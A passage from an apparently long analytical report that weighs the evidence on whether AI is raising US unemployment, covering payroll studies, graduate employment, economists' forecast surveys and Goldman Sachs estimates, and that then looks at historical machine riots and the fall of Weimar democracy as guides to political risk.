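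breakeven job growth = growth in adult population × participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

At November's rates, the economy needs about 89,000 more jobs a month if the adult population grows by 150,000 a month, but only 24,000 if low immigration reduces that growth to 40,000. CEPR (2026), a Washington think tank, said in its preview of the May jobs report that job growth of just under 25,000 a month might be close to breakeven.

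Ageing lowers the breakeven rate further, since most people over 65 neither work nor look for work. If ageing cuts the participation rate by 0.2 percentage points a year, about 550,000 people leave the labour force each year, and the breakeven rate is about 44,000 jobs a month lower. With population growth of 40,000 a month, the economy could then lose 20,000 jobs a month without unemployment rising.

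The same arithmetic could hide displacement. If AI pushed 300,000 people a year into early retirement, the participation rate would fall by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, which would be hard to tell apart from the effect of ageing. Employment among people aged 25 to 54 is a better guide, because few of them are students or pensioners. Lichtenberg reports that employment in this group was near its highest level in decades in mid-2026, so AI is unlikely to have pushed large numbers of people this age out of work by then.

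### Comparing occupations

National totals combine AI's effect with other influences on the economy, so researchers compare occupations that differ in their exposure to AI. The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks the occupational mix, the share of workers in each occupation. If clerks fall from 10 to 9 percent of workers and nurses rise from 5 to 6 percent, the mix has changed by one percentage point.

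Fortune's *The AI jobs apocalypse is not yet upon us* (2025) described an earlier edition of this work, which found that the occupational mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that most of the shifts had begun by 2021, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 still found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Tracking the occupational mix misses changes within an occupation. For example, if a firm hires experienced accountants instead of junior ones, the mix stays the same.

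Unemployment has also risen by similar amounts among workers with high and low exposure to AI. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) found that it had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and 0.85 points among the least exposed fifth, which looks like a general weakening of the job market. Allwork.Space's *AI Is Starting To Push Young Workers Out Of The Job Market* (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley found a small effect, estimating that AI has added 0.15 percentage points to the unemployment rate, or roughly 250,000 people.

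### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence that AI is reducing employment comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for many US employers. The study followed a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

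Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups fell by about 11 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 percent. If the exposed jobs had kept pace, employment in them would now be 1.10 times its old level instead of 0.89 times, so

shortfall = 1 − 0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 19%

In July 2025 the employment shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25 was 15 percent. Experienced workers had no comparable shortfall. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent for the whole sample. The shortfall is hard to see in the total because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample.

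Firms opened this gap by hiring fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers' chance of leaving or losing a job has fallen at least as much in exposed jobs as in others. German firms responded to industrial robots in much the same way.

Some details suggest that AI is part of the cause. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Anthropic's records show that users mostly hand whole tasks to Claude, but there was no similar pattern in those where users mostly ask it for help. The decline was steepest in the states where people use Claude most. Base pay has followed similar trends in more and less exposed jobs. In Korinek and colleagues' model, unemployment is higher when pay adjusts slowly, so this result slightly favours the pessimists.

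The main weakness is that the gap may be much smaller outside ADP's sample, which has few small firms. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their results with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell behind that in the least exposed fifth by 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data, but by only 2.2 points in the survey, too small a gap to distinguish from zero.

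The two sources give similar figures for professional, information and financial services, with gaps above 20 points in both. Their figures differ for education, health care and public administration, partly because the Census Bureau changed how it weights survey respondents. Some young people whom large firms no longer hire may have found similar jobs at firms outside the sample. The decline at large office employers therefore looks real, but 19 percent is probably too high for the whole country.

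### Longer searches for work

Unemployment can rise without any extra layoffs if people who are out of work take longer to find a job. Once it settles,

unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

where s is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and f is the share of unemployed people who find work. If s is 1 percent and f falls from 25 to 20 percent, the unemployment rate rises from 3.8 to 4.8 percent.

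In *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, Kaymak (2026) found that since late 2022 unemployment has risen more in occupations with greater exposure to AI, especially among young workers. People in these occupations are taking longer to find new jobs, but they are not leaving or losing their jobs any faster.

This conflicts with SIEPR's figures, in which the workers most exposed to AI did no worse than the least exposed. Economists rank occupations by exposure in several ways, and a modest gap can appear under one ranking but not another. A very large effect would probably appear under all of them.

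Richmond Fed economists Borovičková and Macaluso examined how much of the slowdown in job finding AI could explain. In *Worker Types, AI Exposure and the Recent Decline in Job-Finding Rates* (2026), they found that the job-finding rate fell most for people with stable work histories and for those in highly exposed occupations. But in *Aggregate or Structural?* (2026), they calculated that less exposed workers account for about half of the decline since mid-2023. They call AI exposure an important factor but not the dominant one.

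A Dallas Fed analysis also found a link with AI exposure only among the young, but traced it to fewer people moving straight into work from outside the labour force, as students do when they graduate. The unemployment rate does not count people who never start looking for work.

Older workers who lose an exposed job may have an especially hard time. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*, reports a Goldman Sachs finding that people laid off from exposed jobs take about five weeks longer to find work, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most. This fits the payroll data if few experienced workers lose such jobs but those who do struggle to find new ones.

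### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, a labour market research group, and RAISE US, which Gina Raimondo co-founded, tried to count the jobs that employers never filled. They projected the 2005–2019 growth in white-collar employment forward to the present, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026). On that trend, the United States would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million more than the roughly 31.9 million it has. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

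The researchers also found that in industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 percent below its average since 2021. Across the broader economy, that share barely changed.

The fall of 700,000 was observed, but the figure of 1.5 million depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. With the labour force shrinking, employment would probably have fallen below that trend even without AI, and the researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Even if AI had eliminated all 1.5 million jobs, and everyone who would have held them was looking for work, the unemployment rate would be only about 0.9 percentage points higher.

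### Studies that find little or nothing

Students who graduated in 2026 entered the job market when AI agents were far more capable than a year before. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the Current Population Survey to see how they fared. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. They compared June to August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years, because unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year.

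Unemployment among these graduates did not jump, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu also counted graduates who wanted a job but had not searched recently, which added nearly two percentage points to the rate. This wider measure did not rise significantly either, so the narrower one does not seem to miss a large effect from graduates giving up the search.

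The survey includes few people in so narrow a group, so a modest rise might not be statistically significant. The earlier summers are also an imperfect baseline. If firms began hiring fewer graduates in 2023, as the payroll data suggest, the comparison years already include part of AI's effect.

By contrast, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper that compared graduates by field of study, found that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among those with the majors most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Smith (2026), in *AI plays a role in weak labor market for college graduates*, likewise concluded that AI has reduced demand for people in jobs whose tasks it does more efficiently.

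These findings need not contradict Fairlie and Wu's. If a fifth of graduates had the most exposed majors, a fall of 5 percentage points in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by one point, which could easily go undetected in the Current Population Survey. A programmer who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed.

McCrory's July 2026 assessment covered workers of all ages. He compared unemployment among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates with unemployment among everyone else, and found that the exposed group had not fallen behind. He did notice weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) had earlier proposed a measure of exposure that combines what AI could do in theory with what people use it for, giving more weight to automation, which should detect early effects better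 than a measure based on theory alone. McCrory works for Anthropic, which benefits from calm about job losses, though his conclusion also contradicts the forecast in his chief executive's famous warning.

The most detailed evidence from outside the United States comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys to official records of each person's pay and hours. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), surveying 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2023 and 2024. The workers were in 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants and customer support staff. The researchers compared workers who used AI chatbots with those who did not, and workplaces that encouraged their use with those that did not, before and after the tools appeared.

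Chatbots had no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours in any of the occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1 percent. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time, too little to change how many people an employer needs. The result is convincing for the chatbots of 2023 and 2024, but it provides little evidence about agents that complete a day's work by themselves. A comparison between workplaces also cannot detect an effect that is the same in all of them.

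### Interest rates, over-hiring and remote work

The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Higher rates discourage firms from expanding, and many technology firms had hired more people during the pandemic than they turned out to need. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite work by Frank and others showing that jobs exposed to AI were deteriorating before ChatGPT. To separate the effect of AI from these other causes, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether exposed occupations still fell behind occupations that were otherwise similar.

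| Comparing occupations with similar | Gap between the most and least exposed fifths, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| (no adjustment) | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Amounts of remote work | 15.2 points |
| Shares of college graduates | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates seem to explain almost none of the gap. The occupations most sensitive to them, such as those in construction, tend to have little exposure to AI, so higher rates should, if anything, have narrowed the gap. However, the measure of sensitivity comes from data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may understate the effect of higher rates on software and consulting firms.

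Over-hiring is a weaker explanation for the decline than it first appears. Leaving out technology firms and computer occupations barely changes the result, and the timing does not fit well. Young people's employment in exposed jobs rose about 13 points relative to other jobs early in the pandemic and was back to its pre-pandemic position by November 2022. If firms had only been correcting for over-hiring, the decline should have stopped there, but it continued for about another 17 points.

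Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. CIO Dive describes New York Fed research in which unemployment in remote-capable jobs rose by a percentage point among young workers but fell slightly among older ones. One large firm was willing to train beginners who sat near their colleagues but otherwise avoided hiring them. Fairlie and Wu also found some evidence linking graduates' unemployment in 2026 to remote work. Adjusting for remote work removes only a small part of the gap in the payroll data, but Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles, found that it accounted for much more.

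Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, but it is impossible to tell from the statistics whether the adjustment is right. The pandemic disrupted the schooling of people now in their early twenties, which may have made employers warier of new graduates. But AI is also best at the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's own effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the figures with and without this adjustment as the two ends of a range. When they adjust for all three factors at once, the remaining 8 points are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

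According to Business Journal Daily, earlier research by Kaymak and Alexander Cline found that young graduates' advantage in finding work began to change after 2000, long before AI could have been responsible. AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office jobs, but nobody has yet shown how much of the decline it caused.

### Companies that blame AI for layoffs

Company announcements give only a partial picture of job losses from AI, because employers never announce most layoffs. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tallies announced job cuts, counted about 1.2 million by US employers in 2025, and employers cited AI for about 55,000 of them. In a normal year, the US has around 20 million layoffs and dismissals.

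Employers also have reasons to misstate the cause. An executive who hired too many people, or whose sales are falling, can tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, called AI a convenient scapegoat and said that until December 2025 it was "not actually good enough" to do the jobs that firms were cutting. He invests in AI companies and would rather the public did not blame them, but he is right that a layoff in 2024 must have had another cause if no AI system could do the work at the time. His argument does not apply to layoffs after December 2025. Other employers may keep quiet about AI to avoid angering staff and politicians, so the announced total could be too high or too low.

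A company that dismisses people to pay for data centres is cutting jobs because of AI, even if no machine takes over their tasks. The effect on the workers is the same as if AI had replaced them, but these layoffs depend on the investment boom and are weak evidence of what AI can do.

Records of what happens to workers are more reliable than statements about motives. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) follows unemployment insurance claims in California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe the results as suggestive evidence of higher layoff rates among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. Nationally, hiring has slowed without extra layoffs, and California's large technology industry may explain the difference.

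The Federal Reserve also gathers accounts from businesses around the country. *The Fed Just Found AI Is Starting to Cost Jobs* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the October edition found AI starting to cause job losses in five of the Fed's 12 districts. Such accounts can pick up a change before the statistics do, but they cannot measure its size, and they depend on the same employers' explanations. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now than it has.

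### What the start of a severe crisis would look like

Employers usually cut hiring before they lay anyone off, so the early months of a severe scenario would bring fewer openings for young people and longer job searches, with few extra layoffs. The United States in 2026 fits that description. But a mild scenario would begin the same way, and an ordinary "low hire, low fire" job market, as one economist called November's, would look similar. Because all three would produce roughly the same data at this point, the data barely change their relative odds.

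Later stages would be easier to tell apart. In a severe scenario, experienced workers in exposed occupations would start to lose their jobs faster than other workers, and office pay would fall relative to pay for physical work. Neither has happened nationally. The hiring gap would also spread to older age groups. Among people aged 26 to 30, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a statistically significant gap of about 7 points in the firms they followed from 2021. In the narrower set of firms they could follow from 2018, the gap is about 5 points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Some of the gap may reflect the original group growing older, since someone who wasn't hired at 23 in 2023 turned 26 in 2026.

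Long-term unemployment is another early sign to watch, because it rises when displaced workers cannot move into other occupations. The Minneapolis Fed's *Are Americans still looking?* (2026) reports that the rate has been stable since August 2025. But in most groups, people who have searched for six months or more make up a larger share of the unemployed than before the pandemic, and graduates are losing some of their usual protection.

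Current data show that AI has not caused mass unemployment and that a rapid rise probably had not begun by November 2026. A rapid rise could still begin in 2027, because AI agents have only recently become capable of long pieces of work and most firms still use them lightly. To reach even 10 percent by May 2030, the end of the window in Amodei's original forecast, unemployment would have to rise by an average of 1.7 percentage points a year from now on. The monthly rate has a margin of error of about 0.2 points, so a steady rise at that pace would be unmistakable within six months, unless many people who lost their jobs stopped looking for work.

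## What economists forecast, and why they disagree

Current data fit both a mild and a severe future, so forecasts depend heavily on expert judgement. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed forecasts so far. The median economist surveyed does not expect mass unemployment, even if AI outperforms people at most kinds of work by 2030, but does expect millions of people to leave the labour force in that case.

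### The survey and its three scenarios

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Respondents took eight hours on average to complete it.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate one, it can handle almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. It outperforms every freelance programmer, paralegal and customer service agent, and robots can work in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. Respondents had to judge for themselves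 how quickly employers would adopt AI.

On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13 percent and the public gave it 18 percent.

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, and only about 3 percent completed the survey. The economists who completed it were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the group of famous economists, which included Nobel laureates. Weighting the answers by experience and region barely changed the results, but it cannot correct for an unusual interest in AI among people willing to spend a working day on the subject.

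### What they expect if progress is rapid

The table gives median forecasts. The "overall" column is what economists expect after allowing for all three scenarios.

| | Recent level | Economists, overall, 2050 | Economists, rapid, 2030 | Economists, rapid, 2050 | AI experts, rapid, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 5.3% |
| Unemployment rate | 4% | 5% | 6% | 6% | 8% |
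| Participation rate | 62.6% | 58.3% | 59.1% | 55% | 54% |
| Labour share | 55% | 50% | 52% | 45% | 40% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71% | 75% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Median household income, adjusted for inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $87,000 | $100,000 | $95,000 |

Even the AI experts expect unemployment to stay below 10 percent. The richest tenth would hold 80 percent of US wealth, a share they last held in 1939, but the typical household would still be better off than today.

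The forecast for the participation rate is more worrying. Economists expect it to fall to 55 percent in the rapid scenario, lower than at any time since official records began in 1948. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall to AI by comparing this forecast with the 59.2 percent that economists expect in the slow scenario. In an adult population of 270 million, the difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which they round down to 10 million lost jobs.

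On these medians, about 52 of every 100 adults would have a job in 2050, 3 would be looking for one, and 4 would have left the labour force because of AI. If those 4 were counted as looking for work, the unemployment rate would be about 13 percent, so a forecast of 6 percent unemployment can include a large loss of work. The 13 percent figure overstates the hardship if some of the 4 had retired early on their savings, and the decline in employment would take more than two decades.

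The estimate of 10 million also depends on the participation rate expected without rapid progress. The Congressional Budget Office expects a rate of about 62 percent in 2050, well above the economists' figure for the slow scenario. A rate of 55 percent instead of 62 would mean about 19 million fewer people in the labour force.

Economists are very uncertain about these forecasts. Their 80 percent interval for labor force participation in 2050, given rapid progress, runs from 45.5 to 61 percent. When Karger and colleagues pooled the individual forecasts, they found about a one in seven chance that participation would fall below 45 percent in that scenario. Multiplying this by the 14 percent chance of rapid progress gives about a 2 percent chance that rapid progress occurs and participation falls that low.

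### The reasons they gave

Economists who expected modest growth mostly wrote that businesses would be slow to adopt AI. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars and low immigration, or to the years it takes to build power stations and data centres.

A few respondents considered much worse outcomes. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, lists war, existential risk and "societal unrest or collapse" among the possible drags on GDP growth that they raised. Nobody asked the economists how likely a collapse was, so the survey provides no estimate for the last step of the argument.

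In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a different panel about political breakdown. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees a roughly 25 percent chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. The experts who expected more authoritarian states wrote mainly about surveillance, censorship and repression, so the figure is not an estimate of unemployment's political effects.

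Slow adoption explains the forecasts for 2030 better than those for 2050. If progress is rapid, the economists expect generative AI to assist with 24 percent of working hours in 2030 and 62 percent in 2050, so most of the delay would be over by then. For unemployment to be 6 percent in 2050, AI would have to mainly help workers, or new jobs would have to appear for those it displaced. The economists expect care and service work to grow from 46 to 57 percent of the labour force, even though robots in this scenario can do most physical work. Either they believe customers will insist on human carers and waiters, or they doubt that robots will become so capable. Written answers suggest that some respondents assumed slower progress in robotics than the scenario described.

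### What experts disagree about

Two economists may give different forecasts because they disagree about how capable AI will be, or about what capable AI would do to the economy. To separate the two, Karger and colleagues used a standard rule about variance, which measures how widely possible outcomes spread:

total variance = average variance within each scenario + variance between the scenarios' averages

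They then split both parts into the uncertainty each economist reported and the differences between economists.

| Share of total variance in economists' forecasts | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty | 84% | 60% |
| Disagreement about what happens within a scenario | 16% | 40% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.2% |

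Differing views of AI's capabilities therefore explain little of the disagreement among economists. The economist Tom Cunningham concluded the opposite in 2025, writing that the disagreement "is about the AI, not about the economics". Tyler Cowen highlighted the new result in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*, and expects the survey to remain the best set of estimates for some time.

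An example shows why the figure in the last row is so small. Suppose two economists both expect participation of 55 percent if progress is rapid and 59 percent otherwise. One gives rapid progress a 10 percent chance and the other 30 percent. Their overall forecasts are 58.6 and 57.8 percent, less than a point apart. If both expected participation of 30 percent in the rapid scenario, their overall forecasts would be 56.1 and 50.3 percent. Disagreement about capability matters little in the survey partly because most respondents think even very capable AI would change the economy only moderately. It would matter a great deal among people who expect drastic effects.

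The calculation also combines the slow and moderate scenarios. An economist who expects slow progress and one who expects moderate progress disagree about AI, but the method counts any resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. For participation in 2050, the combined scenario accounts for about 32 of the 40 percentage points in the table's middle row, and some of that is probably disagreement about ageing and immigration. The survey shows that economists who imagine the same very capable AI expect different results from it, but it is weaker evidence that this is the main reason they disagree.

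### Whether the 14 percent is out of date

AI has improved a great deal since the survey closed. Agents now often finish day-long software jobs, so in software AI has already reached the slow scenario's level for 2030. AI has also improved faster than forecasters expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes an April and May 2026 survey that asked about a test run by the evaluation group METR. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80 percent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before this second survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

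If the slow scenario were ruled out and the other two kept in the same proportion, the chance of the rapid one would rise from 14 to 23 percent. Progress this fast should also make rapid progress more likely compared with moderate progress, at least for mental work. But it provides much less evidence about robots, which the rapid scenario also requires.

The median economist on a separate panel, which answered similar questions in February and early March 2026, gave the rapid scenario 20 percent, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. The gap may come from who took part or how the question was worded rather than from new evidence about AI, since *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel”* (2025), a critique of that panel, quotes an average of 23 percent among its experts already in 2025.

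The 14 percent comes from asking respondents to predict which of the three scenarios a panel of experts would choose as the best overall match. A world with excellent office AI but clumsy robots might count as moderate, even though it could be enough to make Amodei's forecast about white-collar jobs come true. AI that can do most office work by 2030 is therefore more likely than the full rapid scenario, and probably much more likely by now.

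By the economists' own numbers, though, raising the chance of rapid progress from 14 to 23 percent lowers their expected labor force participation rate in 2050 by only about a third of a percentage point. Whether they are right about what such AI would do matters much more.

### Whether economists are the right judges

Economists know more than AI researchers about how slowly firms change and how labour markets adjust, but AI researchers may have a better idea of what the rapid scenario would be like. They also expect more disruption. In the separate panel, the median economist expected participation of about 60 percent in 2030 if progress was rapid, while at least a quarter of the 51 computer scientists expected 45 percent or less.

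Past accuracy does not settle who is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with subject experts on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate. Both groups badly underestimated AI in mathematics. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and it did (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for tests of AI research skills was mostly right. None of these results measures skill at predicting how an economy responds to an unprecedented technology.

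The survey's design may also have favoured moderate answers. Its web pages displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to those data. They offered prizes for good reasoning rather than accuracy, because nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet. The economists' forecasts deserve most weight on questions where history is a reasonable guide, such as how fast adoption will be over the next few years. In their forecasts for 2050 that assume rapid AI progress, the wide intervals are more informative than the medians.

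### Goldman Sachs and the next recession

Goldman Sachs expects AI to displace many workers but not to cause lasting unemployment. The bank sells advice to investors and companies, so it has a commercial interest in expectations of large gains from AI. In its June 2026 podcast *How will AI impact the labor market*, Goldman economist Joseph Briggs assumes that AI will raise productivity by 15 percent once firms have fully adopted it. He uses the historical link between such gains and job losses to estimate that AI will displace about 9 percent of US workers, or 15 million people, over ten years. This implies that each 1 percent gain in productivity displaces 0.6 percent of workers.

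Briggs expects new jobs to absorb displaced workers. The US economy creates about 30 million jobs a year and eliminates 29 million. Creating 5 percent more would add 1.5 million a year, or 15 million over the decade, but these jobs can absorb displaced workers only if those workers can do them. Briggs also expects displacement to raise unemployment by less than one percentage point in any year if the job losses are spread out. Acemoglu, on the same podcast, expects net job losses of less than 2 to 4 percent within five years.

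Briggs's later research casts doubt on an even spread. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an October note in which Briggs found that firms have tended to automate during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerk and machine operator, was stable while the economy grew but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not return to its earlier level. Across 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4 percent over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. The note also estimates that slower hiring could reduce employment by a further 3 percent.

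Goldman attributes this to companies using recessions to reorganize and lay off less productive staff. That is plausible because managers often keep people they could do without. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, cites the political writer Richard Hanania, who says managers do this for reasons such as wanting people to boss around and not wanting to feel like a bad guy. Hanania uses these reasons to argue that AI will change less than people fear, but managers can act on them more easily when profits are good.

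The evidence for this timing comes from only four recessions, and other forces besides automation were reducing employment during them. Factories cut jobs in any slump, and after 2001 Chinese imports permanently eliminated many factory jobs. The lasting drop in routine clerical work is harder to explain by slumps or imports.

In its outlook for 2027, published in November, Goldman does not forecast a recession. It expects another year of little hiring and few layoffs, with AI displacing more workers after that. Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*, reports that a more recent Goldman analysis finds AI's effect increasingly visible, though only in a few industries. If companies do delay layoffs until a recession, low unemployment during a boom is weak evidence that AI will not displace many people.

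The delay would also make the same number of layoffs more dangerous. Suppose half of Goldman's 15 million workers lost their jobs during a two-year recession, and half of those were still looking for work at the end. They would add about 2 percentage points to the unemployment rate. If the recession itself added 5 points, as the one after 2007 did, unemployment would rise from 4 to about 11 percent. That would count as mass unemployment only if the rate stayed near 11 percent for years.

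## Whether mass unemployment leads to unrest or political breakdown

Economic models estimate unemployment or income, so they leave out premise 5, that hardship leads to unrest or political breakdown. The evidence for it comes from history and studies of voting. Mass unemployment has often led to protests and helped extreme parties, but most established democracies that experienced it survived. In Germany, where democracy fell in 1933, spending cuts, bank failures and a young, divided political system added to the damage from unemployment.

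### Revolt against machines

Between 1811 and 1816, textile workers in the English Midlands and North who called themselves Luddites broke knitting frames, shearing frames and power looms. Many were skilled men whose pay was falling while bread was expensive and war had cut exports. They never came close to overthrowing the government, which sent about 12,000 soldiers, made frame-breaking punishable by death, and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

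A larger revolt broke out on farms in 1830. Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a farm labourer's winter income. Threshing machines, which made each worker five to ten times as productive, spread quickly after 1810. From August 1830, labourers broke machines, set fires and attacked officials in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties, in the name of an invented leader called Captain Swing.

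In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to identify which of 9,674 parishes had threshing machines. Riots broke out in 26 percent of the parishes with machines and 14 percent of those without. Winter unemployment was only about two percentage points higher where the machines had spread, so the riots did not require anything like mass unemployment.

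This comparison could mislead if farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, which English farmers grew less often on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil had more machines and more riots, although they had been no more restless before 1830. Using this method, they estimated that each recorded machine caused about 6.5 extra riots. Multiplying that figure by the number of recorded machines gives more riots than took place, so the study is better evidence that machines caused riots than of how many they caused.

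Riots were less likely where workers could look for work elsewhere. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing centre, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Both comparisons are more tentative because they don't use the soil method. Voth told the American Economic Association that the riots were like a wildfire, which needs a dry forest as well as a match. Bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium also played a part.

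The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, 19 of which were carried out. The state survived, and Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that the riots helped reformers win the election of 1831, which led Parliament to give more men the vote the following year. The 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that the adoption of new technology and the number of patents grew more slowly for decades in the areas that had rioted, so unrest can slow automation as well as result from it.

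### Why German democracy fell

The Great Depression put much greater strain on governments. The table compares three countries in the 1930s with two that had similar unemployment after 2010.

| | Peak unemployment | Fall in output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1932 | About 30% of employees | More than 25% | Dictatorship from 1933 |
| United States, 1933 | About 25% | About 26% | Democracy survived |
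| Britain, 1932 | About 22% of insured workers | About 6% | Democracy survived |
| Greece, 2013 | 27.5% | About 26% | Democracy survived |
| Spain, 2013 | 26% | About 9% | Democracy survived |

Germany and the United States suffered about equally in the Great Depression, so the size of the slump alone cannot explain why only Germany became a dictatorship.

The Nazi party's share of the vote rose from under 3 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932, while the number of unemployed rose from 1.4 million to 5.6 million. Most of the unemployed, however, seem to have voted for other parties. *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler* (King, Rosen and colleagues, 2008) estimated how different groups voted by comparing election results with census data in 681 districts. Unemployed people who turned against the government mainly chose the Communists, whose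 policies were aimed at them, or, in Protestant areas, the Social Democrats.

The Nazis got their most disproportionate support from people whose incomes had collapsed but who were unlikely to become unemployed. King and colleagues call them the "working poor": shopkeepers, craftsmen, small farmers, self-employed lawyers, domestic workers and people who helped in a family business. The Nazis promised this group private property, cheap credit and protection from big business. In Catholic areas, domestic and farm workers mostly stayed with the Catholic Centre party, which the Church and its welfare organizations supported.

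The ballot was secret, so these are inferences. For each district, the method has to estimate 30 numbers from 11 known totals. It implies that more than 90 percent of self-employed people in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi in July 1932, which seems too high. The ranking of the groups is more reliable than the percentages.

If AI had similar effects, falling pay could be as politically dangerous as unemployment. Office workers who kept their jobs but lost 42 percent of their pay, as in one version of Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, would be in a similar position to the German shopkeepers.

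Unemployed people who voted Communist still contributed to the breakdown, because the Communists also wanted to replace the republic. After July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats in parliament, so no government could win a majority without one of them. Hitler became chancellor without winning a majority. President Hindenburg appointed him in January 1933, after the Nazis' share of the vote had slipped to 33 percent in November 1932.

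### Spending cuts and bank failures

Heinrich Brüning, the German chancellor from March 1930 to May 1932, responded to the slump by cutting spending and raising taxes, mostly through emergency decrees. In real terms, state spending fell by 8 percent and national spending by 14 percent between 1930 and 1932. His government also restricted unemployment benefits as more people needed them.

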